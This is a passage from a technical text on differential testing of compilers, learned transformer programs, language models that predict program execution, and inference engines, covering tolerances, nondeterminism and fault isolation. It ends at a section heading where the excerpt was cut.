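The formula applies to the 2,000 states on which Norton tested the matrix processor in *threshold-computers*, because Norton drew them uniformly at random. With no failures in the test, the upper limit on failing states is 0.15% of the 2^173 possible states. But real programs visit only a tiny and unusual part of that range, where the processor could fail more often. Repeated steps of one program also don't count as separate draws, because a loop that executes 1,000 instructions may repeat the same few cases hundreds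 of times.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a nuclear reactor's protection software, whose target was fewer than one failure per 1,000 demands. A simulator could produce demands statistically representative of real ones. Running 4,603 such demands without a failure gives 99% confidence that the software meets the target.

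If the tester repairs the fault after a failure and starts the same test again, even unreliable software will eventually pass by luck. Their rule therefore takes earlier results into account. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without failing. If the first failure comes at the very end of the original test, another 2,033 are enough. The rule doesn't account for repairs that introduce new faults. A tester who has corrected Loom several times should use fresh random inputs, since passing the old ones shows mainly that the corrections worked.

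### Random programs and the example of Csmith

Random pairs of numbers test one instruction at a time. To test sequences of instructions, a tester can generate whole programs. The best-known generator is Csmith. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes using it for three years to look for compiler errors and reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, for example, compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

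Csmith builds a C program piece by piece:

1. It chooses a construct at random, such as a loop or an assignment, and rejects it if C doesn't allow it at that point.
2. It picks the variables and functions that the construct needs, or creates new ones.
3. It works out what every pointer might now point to.
4. It runs safety checks and deletes the new piece if any check fails.

The finished program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers and compares the checksums.

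Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding undefined behaviour, for which the language standard specifies no result. *Solsmith* (2025) explains that if a test program contains undefined behaviour, a tester can't tell from an unexpected output whether the compiler has a bug. For example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. Some compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, yet made the largest integer plus one equal to the most negative integer. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options.

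Csmith leaves out some risky constructs, such as recursion. It adds run-time checks around arithmetic that might overflow and uses remainders to keep array indices within bounds. These precautions slow down generation. *Liveness-Driven Random Program Generation* (2017) reports that Csmith needed 871 seconds to generate 1,000 files, while a simpler generator needed 124.

Some of the findings are useful for testing networks. About 10% of Csmith's programs apparently never stopped, so the tests needed time limits. Large programs, around 81 kilobytes, found the most distinct crashes. Adding random programs to the compilers' own test suites hardly changed code coverage, even though those programs exposed bugs the suites had missed. Yang and colleagues advise fixing common bugs first, because they can hide rare ones.

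Unlike Knight and Leveson, Csmith's developers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Their explanation is that most of the bugs occurred while compilers worked on their internal versions of a program, which differ widely between compilers. This is encouraging for Loom, whose network and interpreter also work very differently inside. But Csmith avoided the unclear parts of the C standard, where shared misunderstandings are most likely.

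A generator for Loom can be much simpler than Csmith. Loom's arithmetic wraps around, so overflow needs no special treatment. An AND with 63 turns any number into a valid pointer for the default 64 data slots. Csmith has to analyse which values are possible, but a Loom generator can run the interpreter as it writes the program and read the exact contents of memory. Loops need more care because the same instruction can operate on different values in each iteration, so the generator should run the complete program on the interpreter and discard any program that breaks a rule or exceeds a step limit.

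Loom would take about 12 days to run a million programs of 100 instructions each. If none showed a difference, we could say with 95% confidence that at most three in a million programs from that generator would show one. This limit would not cover programs the generator can't produce. Csmith, for example, produced no strings or floating-point numbers, so its results don't show how compilers handle them.

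### When FIND has no right answer

Loom's closest equivalent to undefined behaviour in C is a FIND whose search value doesn't occur exactly once. The compiler assumes this never happens but doesn't check.

Suppose the program searches for 9, and slots 5 and 6 both contain it. The slot numbers are 00000101 and 00000110 in binary, and attention averages them digit by digit. The first six digits are the same, but the last two differ. Loom represents binary digits as −1 and +1, so each of those two averages to zero, which is not a valid digit. A decoder that looked only at signs might read the result as any number from 4 to 7. An interpreter that searched from the beginning would return 5, a valid slot.

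If the tester changed the network to return 5, it would match the interpreter but not the definition, which doesn't specify a result. The program has to change instead, because its result depends on which path runs it.

A missing value can be harder to notice. When a value is missing, according to Turkcan, attention selects the closest match or a mixture of close ones. If memory has no 9 but has an 8, which differs in one bit, the network might return the slot that contains 8. The result would look valid, and the program would continue with it.

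Random programs will often break the rule that a FIND's search value must occur exactly once in memory. If all 64 slots and the search value are random bytes, the value occurs exactly once only about 20% of the time. A program with five such searches would satisfy the rule about once in 3,500 attempts. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) describes this as a central difficulty in testing compilers, because few random inputs are valid. For FIND, the generator can avoid this problem by choosing a value that occurs nowhere in memory and writing it to one slot just before the search.

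### Writing down and enforcing preconditions

A precondition is something that must be true before an operation runs for its result to have a meaning. The tester should record every precondition next to the operation's definition, in a form that the interpreter can check. These are the ones that Turkcan gives for memory operations in the default size:

| Operation | Precondition | Accept | Reject |
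|---|---|---|---|
| LOAD | The pointer is from 0 to 63 | 0 and 63 | 64 and 255 |
| STORE | The pointer is from 0 to 63 | 0 and 63 | 64 and 255 |
| FIND | The value occurs in exactly one data slot | One match | No match and two matches |

Writing the rule precisely can also reveal gaps in it. FIND reads its search value from a column. If that column is in data memory, the value already occurs there once, and a second copy anywhere else breaks the rule. The definition should include where a program may keep the search value.

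The interpreter should check each instruction's precondition before executing it. If the check fails, the interpreter should stop and report the instruction's address and the failed condition. The comparison then has three possible outcomes: the paths agree, they differ, or the program is outside the definition. Only programs that stay within the definition count towards n in the zero-failure formula. For C, *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) similarly suggests running small test programs through the reference interpreter of CompCert, a C compiler with machine-checked proofs, to identify undefined behaviour.

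The checks also need tests. Valid programs alone can't show whether the checks catch errors, so the suite also needs programs that break each rule on purpose. The last two columns of the table provide these cases, and each should produce the expected acceptance or error message. Mutation testing can also reveal missing tests. If the tester removes the check for two matches and every test still passes, the suite lacks a test with a duplicate.

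An interpreter that rejects duplicates protects only the programs that run on it. Nothing counts the matches when the network runs alone, so if a program's data can change from run to run, either the compiler has to add instructions that count matches before each FIND, or the program that supplies the data has to guarantee unique values.

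## Networks that learned their computation from data

The earlier tests were for compiled networks, where a disagreement within the rules points to a mistake the designer can correct. A tester can also compare a learned network with a reference if an exact rule determines the right answer, but the result means something different.

A trained network usually agrees with its reference on only some of the inputs, so the result of the comparison is an agreement rate. The designer can seldom trace a disagreement to one wrong weight and correct it, so the usual remedy is to change the training data and train again. Retraining can change every weight, so the tester has to repeat all the earlier tests. Lockstep comparison is rarely possible, because most of the network's intermediate values have no counterpart in the reference.

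### Defining the right answer

The tester has to define the right answer separately from the training labels, because the labels may be incomplete or wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, by Jonathan Lee, Narmeen Oozeer and Philip Quirke of the company Martian, gives an example of each.

In the study's counting task, called histogram, the answer for [1, 5, 1, 2] is [2, 1, 2, 1], because 1 occurs twice and the other values once. A list can contain up to seven values, so the right label is 7 when all seven are the same. A random sample of training lists may include no such list, and the labels then stop at 6. The study still requires the label 7 for these lists.

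For the addition task, Lee and colleagues inherited a program that generated the training examples. It mistakenly treated each answer as one symbol instead of separate digits and limited the second number to one digit, although the task allowed two. Test cases generated by this program would never have included 19 + 22.

### Soft choices, hard choices and Python code

The study uses Transformer Programs, which Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). These are transformers restricted so that software can convert them into Python after training. The state at each position is a list of named variables, such as the symbol at that position. An attention head uses a learned matching rule to compare one variable at its own position with one variable at the other positions. One kind of head copies a value from the closest match, and another adds up values from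 all the matches, so it can count. The feedforward layers are lookup tables. A final classifier adds up the scores for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

Training has to settle which variable each head reads and which values its rule matches. These are all-or-nothing choices, but the training method works by making small adjustments. The network therefore starts with soft choices, in which a head reads a weighted mixture of several variables. Leaving out some random noise that the method adds, option i gets the weight

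w_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T),

where s_i is the option's learned score and T is a setting called the temperature. If two variables have scores of 1.0 and 0.4, their weights are 55% and 45% at T = 3. Training gradually lowers T to 0.01, where the first variable gets practically all the weight. Hardening then selects the highest-scoring option for every choice, and a converter writes the result as Python.

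This gives three execution paths, and a tester can also compare them with a reference:

| Paths compared | What a difference means |
|---|---|
| Soft model and hard model | The answer depended on a mixture that hardening removed |
| Hard model and extracted Python | The conversion to code introduced an error |
| Extracted Python and reference | The extracted program is wrong for this input |

Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as functionally identical to the transformer. Lee and colleagues score the three forms separately, which is necessary because their accuracy can differ widely. In one addition run, after 71 passes through the training data, the soft model got 90.50% of whole answers right, while the Python program extracted from the same saved weights got 14.16% right (708 of 5,000 sums).

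The two scores follow slightly different rules. In the addition task, filler symbols take up the unused positions around an answer. A neural model's answer counts as wrong if any filler is wrong, while the Python program's answer is scored only on its digits. The Python rule is more lenient, so the difference in rules can't explain why the Python score is so much lower.

Hardening is probably the cause. If the run followed the study's usual schedule over its 500 passes, the temperature was still about 1.3 at that point. At that temperature, two options with scores of 1.0 and 0.4 would have weights of 61% and 39%. Scoring the hard neural model on the same 5,000 sums would show whether the conversion to Python also contributed.

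Training for longer brought the choices closer to their final form but did not preserve the accuracy, which ended at 56.12%. In another task, double histogram, the network reports how many different values occur equally often. All five training runs on an improved data set exceeded 99.89% with soft choices, but their final scores were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. Testing the soft model therefore can't replace testing the program that people will use.

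### Correct symbols and correct answers

Earlier work on Transformer Programs reported token accuracy, the share of individual output symbols that are correct. Lee and colleagues also report sequence accuracy, the share of answers in which every scored symbol is correct. A network that got exactly one of four digits wrong in every sum would have a token accuracy of 75% and a sequence accuracy of zero. The best addition model from the first round of training came close to this.

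| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

These figures are also favourable because each comes from a model selected from 240 that the researchers trained for the task. In one set of five addition runs, three models got no whole answers right. A single network trained this way would probably score lower.

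Sequence accuracy is the better measure when a partly correct answer is useless, as it is for a sum. Token accuracy can still help locate errors. For example, a network that always gets the first digit wrong probably carries incorrectly.

### Seven copies of 4

When Lee and colleagues used a solver to search for failures in the histogram program with the perfect sampled score, they found that it gave the wrong answer for seven copies of 4. It returned 6 at every position. They ran the extracted Python code on this list to confirm the error and then traced the calculation:

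1. A matching rule marks every position that contains a 4.
2. A sum over the marked positions gives 7, which is correct.
3. The classifier loads a table of scores with one column for each possible answer, from 1 to 6.
4. The program adds up the scores and returns the answer with the highest total, 6.

This program can't return 7 for any input because its columns come from the labels in the training data, which contained no list with a count of 7. There are 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and only six of them have a count of 7, one for each symbol. A random sample can easily miss all six. A tester who chose boundary values from the definition would probably have tried one of these lists, since seven is the largest possible count.

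The paper also includes some handwritten Transformer Programs. The one for the histogram task needs only one layer and one counting head, while the learned program had four layers. The handwritten program shows that the architecture can represent a correct solution, so the fault must lie in the training or the data.

### Forty-two errors in 335,922 lists

Lee and colleagues ran another baseline model on every possible list to find out how common such failures were. This model had the same layout as the first but was trained separately. It got 42 lists wrong, including all six that need a 7. The other 36 were among the 216 lists in which one value occurs exactly six times.

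A lack of training examples probably explains those 36 errors. If 16,000 training lists were a uniform sample of the domain, only about ten of them would contain a value that occurs six times. The missing label can't explain the errors, because 6 was an available answer.

A sampled test could easily miss all 42 errors. Suppose a tester draws 2,000 lists uniformly at random, which is the size of the test sets that Friedman and colleagues used for such tasks. The chance of missing every error is

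(1 − 42/335,922)^2000 ≈ 0.78.

About 78% of tests that each draw 2,000 lists uniformly would report a perfect score. That figure does not apply to the study's own test, because the researchers requested about 20,000 examples for each task, and the number they used depended on duplicates and on how they divided the data. With uniform draws, a tester would need about 24,000 lists for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 2,000 lists produced no errors, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 0.15%, which would still allow about 500 wrong lists.

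The researchers then changed the training data. They constructed 45% of the lists so that one value occurred unusually often, and 60% of those lists repeated a single value throughout. They retrained the whole network from five random starting points and ran all five hard models on every list of one to seven values from six symbols. None made a mistake, so the five models are correct on all of these lists, but the test did not cover longer ones.

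One of the retrained programs uses a method that a programmer would be unlikely to choose. Given seven copies of 4, it counts seven at each position and then adds the seven counts to get 49. In the classifier, the direct count raises the score for 6 relative to 7 by about 16 points. The total of 49 raises 7 relative to 6 by about 90, and everything else raises 6 relative to 7 by about 61, so 7 scores higher by about 13. No line of a reference program corresponds to these scores. A reader of the code can follow the calculation for one list, but only the exhaustive check shows that the scores give the right answer for every list.

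### When a repair makes things worse

The same approach worked poorly for sorting. Five baseline models made between 4 and 20 errors each on the 19,530 possible lists of up to six values. Training on more lists with repeated values corrected the errors on lists of six equal values, but the average number of errors rose from 11 to 48. Rerunning only the corrected cases would not have revealed this increase.

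Lee and colleagues suggest that the repeated examples had displaced other useful ones. They tried several mixtures, and after about 30 retraining runs they had one model that sorted every list correctly. Other models trained on the same mixture made as many as 68 errors. Because the researchers tested every list, picking the best of 30 models doesn't weaken the result for that one. On a small sample, a faulty model could have scored 100% by luck. However, the training method can't be relied on to produce another model that sorts every list correctly.

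Frequency ranking remained difficult even after retraining. The task is to list the distinct values from most to least frequent. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] the answer is [4, 3, 1], but a baseline program returned [4, 4, 1], even though it had correctly counted four 4s. At the second position, before the count was applied, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 (15.894 against 15.797). The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so the program output 4 again.

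A program trained on new data also counted correctly before returning [4, 1, 1]. A tester who checked only the counts would have passed both programs. Each program has more than 2,000 lines of Python. The researchers explained particular errors but did not work out the whole ranking method.

### Language models in place of an interpreter

A large language model can also serve as an execution path. The tester gives it the text of a program and an input, and asks for the output without letting it run any code. The programming language's interpreter provides the reference output. The test is unusually convenient because the interpreter can supply the right answer for any new input, provided the program always gives the same output for the same input.

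Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, the best-known test of this kind. They had a language model write 102,000 short Python functions with sample inputs, then ran the functions to get the outputs. They removed functions that needed difficult arithmetic or a lot of memory, and chose 800 of the rest, each 3 to 13 lines long. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it first wrote out its reasoning.

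The original questions are now easy for the strongest models. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr measured about 99% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 684 of the functions (*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, 2026). Tests of this ability now use longer programs, intermediate states and altered inputs.

### Checking the steps

Some models write out the program's state after each line, and the tester can compare this trace with the interpreter's. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, trained an early model of this kind. For a loop that subtracts 7 from 10 until the result is zero or less, for example, the model should list the values 10, 3 and −4 and the line that produced each one. On programs from coding competitions, it got 48% of the outputs right but only 33% of the complete traces.

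*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on the traces of more than 120 million Python functions, among other data. On CRUXEval, the model predicted 58% of the outputs correctly when it had to give the return value directly. It reached 88% when it wrote a full trace and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took more than twice as much text. About 97% of the states in its traces matched the interpreter's exactly. As with addition, a small error rate per step becomes a larger one for the whole answer.

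These traces allow something close to a lockstep comparison. The test programs in *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) repeatedly reassign several variables, with lines such as `a, b, c = b, c, a`. At each step, the model must write the next line of the program and then the new values. Its accuracy collapses on programs of more than 64 steps, usually because it copies a line incorrectly and every later state then follows from the wrong instruction. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at each step, the model still reached 90% accuracy on programs of 128 steps. In Loom's terms, the model fails more often at fetching instructions than at executing them.

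The other main weakness was text strings, which made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and how the text is divided depends on the surrounding characters. For example, "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when the model reads "a-.-.b", so the model may fail to find the separator when a program splits the text at "-.". A tester should therefore vary the type of data as well as the length of the program.

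### What happens as programs get longer

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models lists of simple arithmetic steps and compared their answers with those of an ordinary program. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. These averages include formatting failures, in which a model gives no readable answer. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, 63% at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95. The actual decline is much slower, partly because the averages combine models with very different abilities, so a per-step error rate from short programs is a poor guide to accuracy on long ones.

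*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers larger programs and stronger models. The benchmark has 400 cases in Python and C++, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case asks four questions: the final output for a short run, the final output for a long run, and the values of some variables at two points in the long run. The strongest setting was GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning:

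| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 93.0% |
| Final output, long run | 77.0% |
| Variables inside a loop, long run | 65.5% |
| Variables just after the loop, long run | 63.5% |

With reasoning turned off or reduced to a minimum, the same model got only 46% of the short runs right. For the Python programs, the benchmark also compares each model's answers for the short and long runs of the same code. Of the 2,397 pairs, 528 had a right answer only for the short run, and 147 only for the long run.

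Length is probably part of the reason, but longer runs also often have larger numbers and take different branches. The questions about variables use a modified program and require a different answer format. To isolate the effect of length, a tester would have to increase the number of repetitions while keeping the branches and the size of the numbers the same.

Very low scores need the same caution. In *CodeAlchemy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched only 5.6% of traces exactly on a test that deliberately kept the 75 hardest programs in each of 14 languages, so the score is weak evidence about typical code.

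### Answers the model may have seen

CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, so its questions and answers may have entered the training data of later models. Such contamination inflates a model's score relative to its ability to handle new programs.

Spiess and colleagues tested for this kind of weakness by giving each function ten new inputs and running it to get the correct outputs. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% on the original inputs to 79.6% on the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at about 99%. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% when the researchers renamed the variables or rearranged the code without changing what it did.

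Memorised answers would explain these drops, but a model might also reason less carefully about code that looks unfamiliar. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model from the same company, lost almost nothing on the new inputs. The study doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that GPT-5.2's 99% score on the original questions was a poor estimate of how it would do on close variants.

The study also found that GPT-5.2 got all ten new inputs right for 56% of the functions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 97%. If GPT-5.2's errors had been spread evenly over the functions, only about 10% would have had ten right answers. Its errors were concentrated in certain functions, so a tester learns more by trying a few inputs on many programs than by trying many inputs on a few.

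When an input made a function crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right kind of error only 15% of the time, and GPT-5 Nano did so 72% of the time. Part of the problem may be the prompt, which asked the model to complete a statement that the function's result equals some value and so left no natural place to report an error. The histogram program had a stricter version of this problem, since its table had no column for 7. In both cases, the tester should check that the answer format allows every correct answer.

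New inputs prevent a model from repeating a memorised output, but the model may still recognise a well-known algorithm. Changing the rules of the language is a harder test. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), open models received a formal description of a programming language and had to predict whether a program would run without an error. Accuracy dropped sharply when the description swapped or disguised familiar keywords. The models relied heavily on what those keywords normally mean. Such a test needs a reference interpreter that follows the altered rules, since the standard one would give wrong answers.

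### Right answers from wrong steps

A model can give the right output without having followed the program. The figures from Liu and colleagues imply that at least one competition program in seven had a correct output but a faulty trace. Panda and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, where seven of their models reached a correct answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12% to 20% of examples. Some of these steps counted as wrong only because of small rounding errors, since the check allowed a difference of just 0.1%. In other cases, the wrong value may not have affected the final result.

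A model can also reach the right output through a valid shortcut. One contest program in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a running total at each character. The long input repeats "01" 501 times. After each pair of characters, the total is 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on, which is k(k + 1) after k pairs. A model can use this formula to calculate 501 × 502 = 251,502 without simulating 1,002 steps. Its correct answer is then little evidence of how it would handle an irregular string.

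If a tester needs only the output, any route to it is acceptable, but a model meant to find the line where a program goes wrong needs correct intermediate values. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an existing score that penalises a model for a right answer that follows a wrong answer to an earlier question about the same program. A tester can apply the same idea by asking for the variables at a few points in the run and counting an example as correct only if those values and the output all match the interpreter's. An irregular input, such as a random string of zeros and ones, also makes a shortcut like k(k + 1) much harder to find.

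## Checking one engine against another on the same trained model

When nobody can write an interpreter for what a trained model does, a tester can still check whether a fast, optimised engine gives the same results as a plain, slower implementation using the same weights. This tests whether the engine runs the model faithfully and doesn't measure the quality of the model's answers.

A right or wrong answer doesn't by itself show whether an engine ran the model faithfully. In *CRADLE*, Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) ran trained image classifiers on several engines. One correct engine labelled a picture of bananas as tennis balls because the model itself was wrong about that picture, while a faulty engine happened to label it correctly. A tester who judged the engines by the picture's true label would have blamed the correct one.

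For language models, the plain implementation is often Hugging Face's Transformers library. The fast engines include vLLM and SGLang, open-source programs that serve a model to many users at once. They merge operations, rearrange memory and use code written for particular chips. Mistakes in these optimizations can make answers worse without causing an error message.

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma 3 priced a food order on two engines, the Transformers library and a faulty version of vLLM. On both, the model correctly calculated $15 for sandwiches, $3 for chips and $2 for cookies. With Transformers, it added these to get $20 and reached a total of $29 after the delivery fee and tip. With vLLM, it added $15 three times and reached $100. Some of Gemma 3's layers should read the whole text and others only a recent part, but vLLM had limited all of them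 to the recent part. Developers spent months looking for the cause.

### Why two correct engines differ

Two correct engines running the same ordinary model usually produce slightly different results because they use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Language models often use bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so the usual rounding rule turns a sum of 257 into 256.

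The result of adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

Engines often keep more digits while they add, which reduces such differences but doesn't remove them. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a test with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

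The order can change because a graphics card divides the work among many cores. According to Thinking Machines, the operations a language model needs to generate text rarely depend on which core finishes first, so the cores' unpredictable finishing order is not the main reason results vary, although many people assume it is. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same card gives identical results.

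The usual cause is a change in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums for its share of the requests. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the engine may split each sum among several cores and then combine the results. For example, it might add 100 numbers in five groups of 20 instead of one after another. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect the rounding in yours. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics cards can also change a model's answers.

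### How one token changes the rest of a text

A language model gives every possible next token a score. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the reference gives the top two tokens scores of 20.31 and 20.30, while the optimised engine gives them 20.30 and 20.32. The engines then pick different tokens. Each adds its token to the text it uses as its next input, so their inputs differ from then on.

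Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same and ended partway through a sentence about where Feynman was born. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in the other eight. The most common text appeared 78 times. The same engine and weights produced all 1,000 texts, so a tester who required identical texts would have reported hundreds of nonexistent faults.

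The company then rewrote three kinds of operation so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

This makes one engine repeatable, but a second engine will match it exactly only if both round and add in the same way. Thinking Machines got an exact match between the software that trained a model and the software that generated its text after changing both, but a tester seldom has that much control over two engines.

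The tester can instead generate a text with the reference engine, feed that text to both engines and compare their scores for the next token at every position. A different choice at token 103 then has no effect on the comparison at token 104. This is similar to copying the interpreter's state into Loom's table after the two differ.

The scores also help separate harmless changes from suspicious ones. If rounding can move each score by at most t, it can change the order of two tokens only when their scores are within 2t of each other. With t = 0.05, rounding could explain a different top token if the reference's two best scores are 0.01 apart, but if they are 3 apart, something else is wrong.

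### What to compare

The tester can compare the outputs at several levels:

| What the tester compares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Reveals small faults | Needs a suitable tolerance |
| Top token or label | Is easy to interpret | Misses changes lower in the ranking and reacts to near-ties |
| Whole answer | Tests the complete system | One harmless change can alter the rest of the text |
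| Task score, such as accuracy | Shows whether the model has become worse at its task | Misses errors that cancel out |

Pham and colleagues found that a model that identifies dog breeds had the same accuracy, 29.9%, on two engines, although a fault in one engine changed its results. Accuracy stays the same if a fault makes as many right answers wrong as it corrects, so the tester needs to compare the engines' results image by image.

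Their measure gives an engine 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 points if it ranks the image's true label first, second, third, fourth or fifth, and no points otherwise. The distance between two engines is the difference between their scores. For a picture of a petri dish, one engine ranked the true label first and the other left it out of the top five, so the distance was 16. They set the threshold at 8, which is the distance when one engine ranks the true label first and the other ranks it second.

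One study tested 30 models on three engines available through the Keras library and found 12 bugs, including five that caused crashes. Comparing accuracy alone missed 35 of the inconsistencies that the study's measure detected, even when any difference in accuracy counted. The measure needs labelled images, and it ignores an image if neither engine ranks the true label in the top five.

### Setting a tolerance

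When comparing raw scores, the tester has to decide how large a difference to accept. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *D3*, use the formula from the test suites of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for neural networks. Two values x and y agree if

|x − y| ≤ a + r|y|,

where a is a fixed allowance and r is an allowance relative to the size of y. They set a to 0.0005 and r to 0.0001. This permits a difference of 0.0006 when y is 1 and 0.0105 when y is 100. The fixed part is necessary because a purely relative allowance would shrink to nothing as y approached zero.

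Suppose correct engines differ by up to 0.01 and a fault causes a difference of 0.03. A tolerance of 0.1 would hide the fault, while 0.001 would raise false alarms. Anything from 0.01 to just below 0.03 would work, but the tester doesn't know these limits in advance.

The tester can estimate the lower limit for the tolerance by running the reference at several batch sizes and on different hardware and recording the largest differences. Planting faults in a copy of the engine and measuring how much they change the output gives an estimate of the upper limit. If the normal differences overlap with those caused by faults, no tolerance will separate them, and the tester needs another measure. Thinking Machines warns against just raising the tolerance when a test fails.

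Whether a comparison reveals a fault also depends on the inputs. Pham and colleagues found a bug in one engine's batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the values inside a network. It should divide by √(v + ε), where v is the variance of the values and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The faulty engine divided by √v + ε. If ε is 0.001 and v is 1, the two results differ by only 0.05%, so a check with a relative tolerance of 0.1% would miss the fault. If v is 0.0001, the faulty result is about three times the correct one. In one model, the fault caused inconsistent classifications for 580 of 5,000 images.

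A tolerance that suits one part of a model may not suit another. Gu, Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the optimised engine's error with the error that the reference makes at the same precision. They run the reference once more with 32-bit numbers and treat that result, Y, as the standard. If X_T is the output of the optimised engine and X_R is the low-precision output of the reference, the error ratio is

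R = ‖X_T − Y‖ / (‖X_R − Y‖ + ε),

where the double bars denote the overall size of a list of differences and ε again prevents division by zero. For a single value, suppose that Y is 10, the low-precision reference gives 10.04 and the optimised engine gives 9.95. The ratio is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, which is below their limit of 1.5. If the optimised engine gave 10.2, the ratio would be 5.

Their measurements support this limit. For correct components, 99% of the ratios were below 1.41 in every setting they tested, while the faulty components had ratios from 3.13 to 1,094. Raising the limit to 2 or 2.5 hardly changed the results.

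The ratio can still miss a precision problem that both engines share. Suppose both keep a running count in bfloat16. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, so both counts stop at 256. The engines are equally wrong, and the ratio is about 1. One of the bugs in vLLM involved a running total in bfloat16. A tester should therefore also check how far the low-precision reference is from the 32-bit result.

### Changing one thing at a time

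When two outputs differ by too much, the tester has to find out why. If an optimiser made many changes to a model, the simplest method is to apply each change separately.

DiTOX (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025; originally called OODTE) tests the ONNX Optimizer, which rewrites models in the ONNX file format to make them more efficient. The optimiser has 47 passes, each of which makes one kind of change, such as merging two operations or removing an unnecessary one. DiTOX runs the original and optimised models on the same inputs and engine. If the outputs differ, it applies each pass separately to the original model and compares all 47 results with the original. Because every model runs on the same engine, the comparison tests only the optimiser. Testing passes separately can miss faults that appear only when two passes interact.

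The study covered 130 models. With the default passes, 12 either crashed the optimiser or came out invalid. Optimisation changed the output of 28 of the 93 image classifiers and five of the 30 object detectors. Among the seven text models, only GPT-2's output changed, and the difference was negligible. The tests revealed 15 bugs, 14 of them new. Most caused crashes, and only two changed a working model's output.

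The classifiers' top label never changed, but in a version of ResNet50 the top five labels changed for 2% of the images and the top ten for 13%. In other models, the top ten changed for only 0.02% of the images, or about one of the 5,500 tested. Louloudakis and Rajan treat even these changes as faults, because the optimiser isn't supposed to alter the precision of the numbers. But merging operations can change the order of rounding, which might swap two labels with almost equal scores, so one changed image is weak evidence of a bug. Rounding isn't a good enough explanation for changes in 13% of the images.

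For models that locate objects, a check has to compare positions as well as labels. After optimisation, two versions of YOLOv3 agreed with the originals on more than 99% of detections by the usual measures, but their boxes around the objects overlapped with the original boxes by only 85% on average.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to software that trains a model on several processors. A model trained on the same data should give equivalent predictions whether training uses one processor or eight. Their tool, D3, generates random models and trains each one several times, varying the number of processors and how the model is divided among them. It then compares the predictions with those from ordinary training on the same inputs.

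One bug involved gradients, the numbers the training software uses to adjust each weight. If two processors calculate gradients of 0.3 and 0.5 for the same weight, the software should average them to get 0.4. A large company's software added them instead, which would give 0.8. The company trained its models on as many as 128 processors and later updated them on fewer, which changed the size of the adjustments. The models became less accurate, and the company lost revenue. The problem isn't obvious from a single training step, but D3 can detect it by comparing training on one processor with training on two.

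D3 found 16,073 inconsistencies but only 21 bugs, 12 of them new. Wang and colleagues grouped the inconsistencies by the layer where the difference grew fastest and investigated a few from each group. When they could find a fix, they applied it and repeated the tests. The inconsistencies that disappeared were caused by the bug they had just fixed. Without this step, developers could waste time on hundreds of reports of the same bug.

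### Comparing values inside the model

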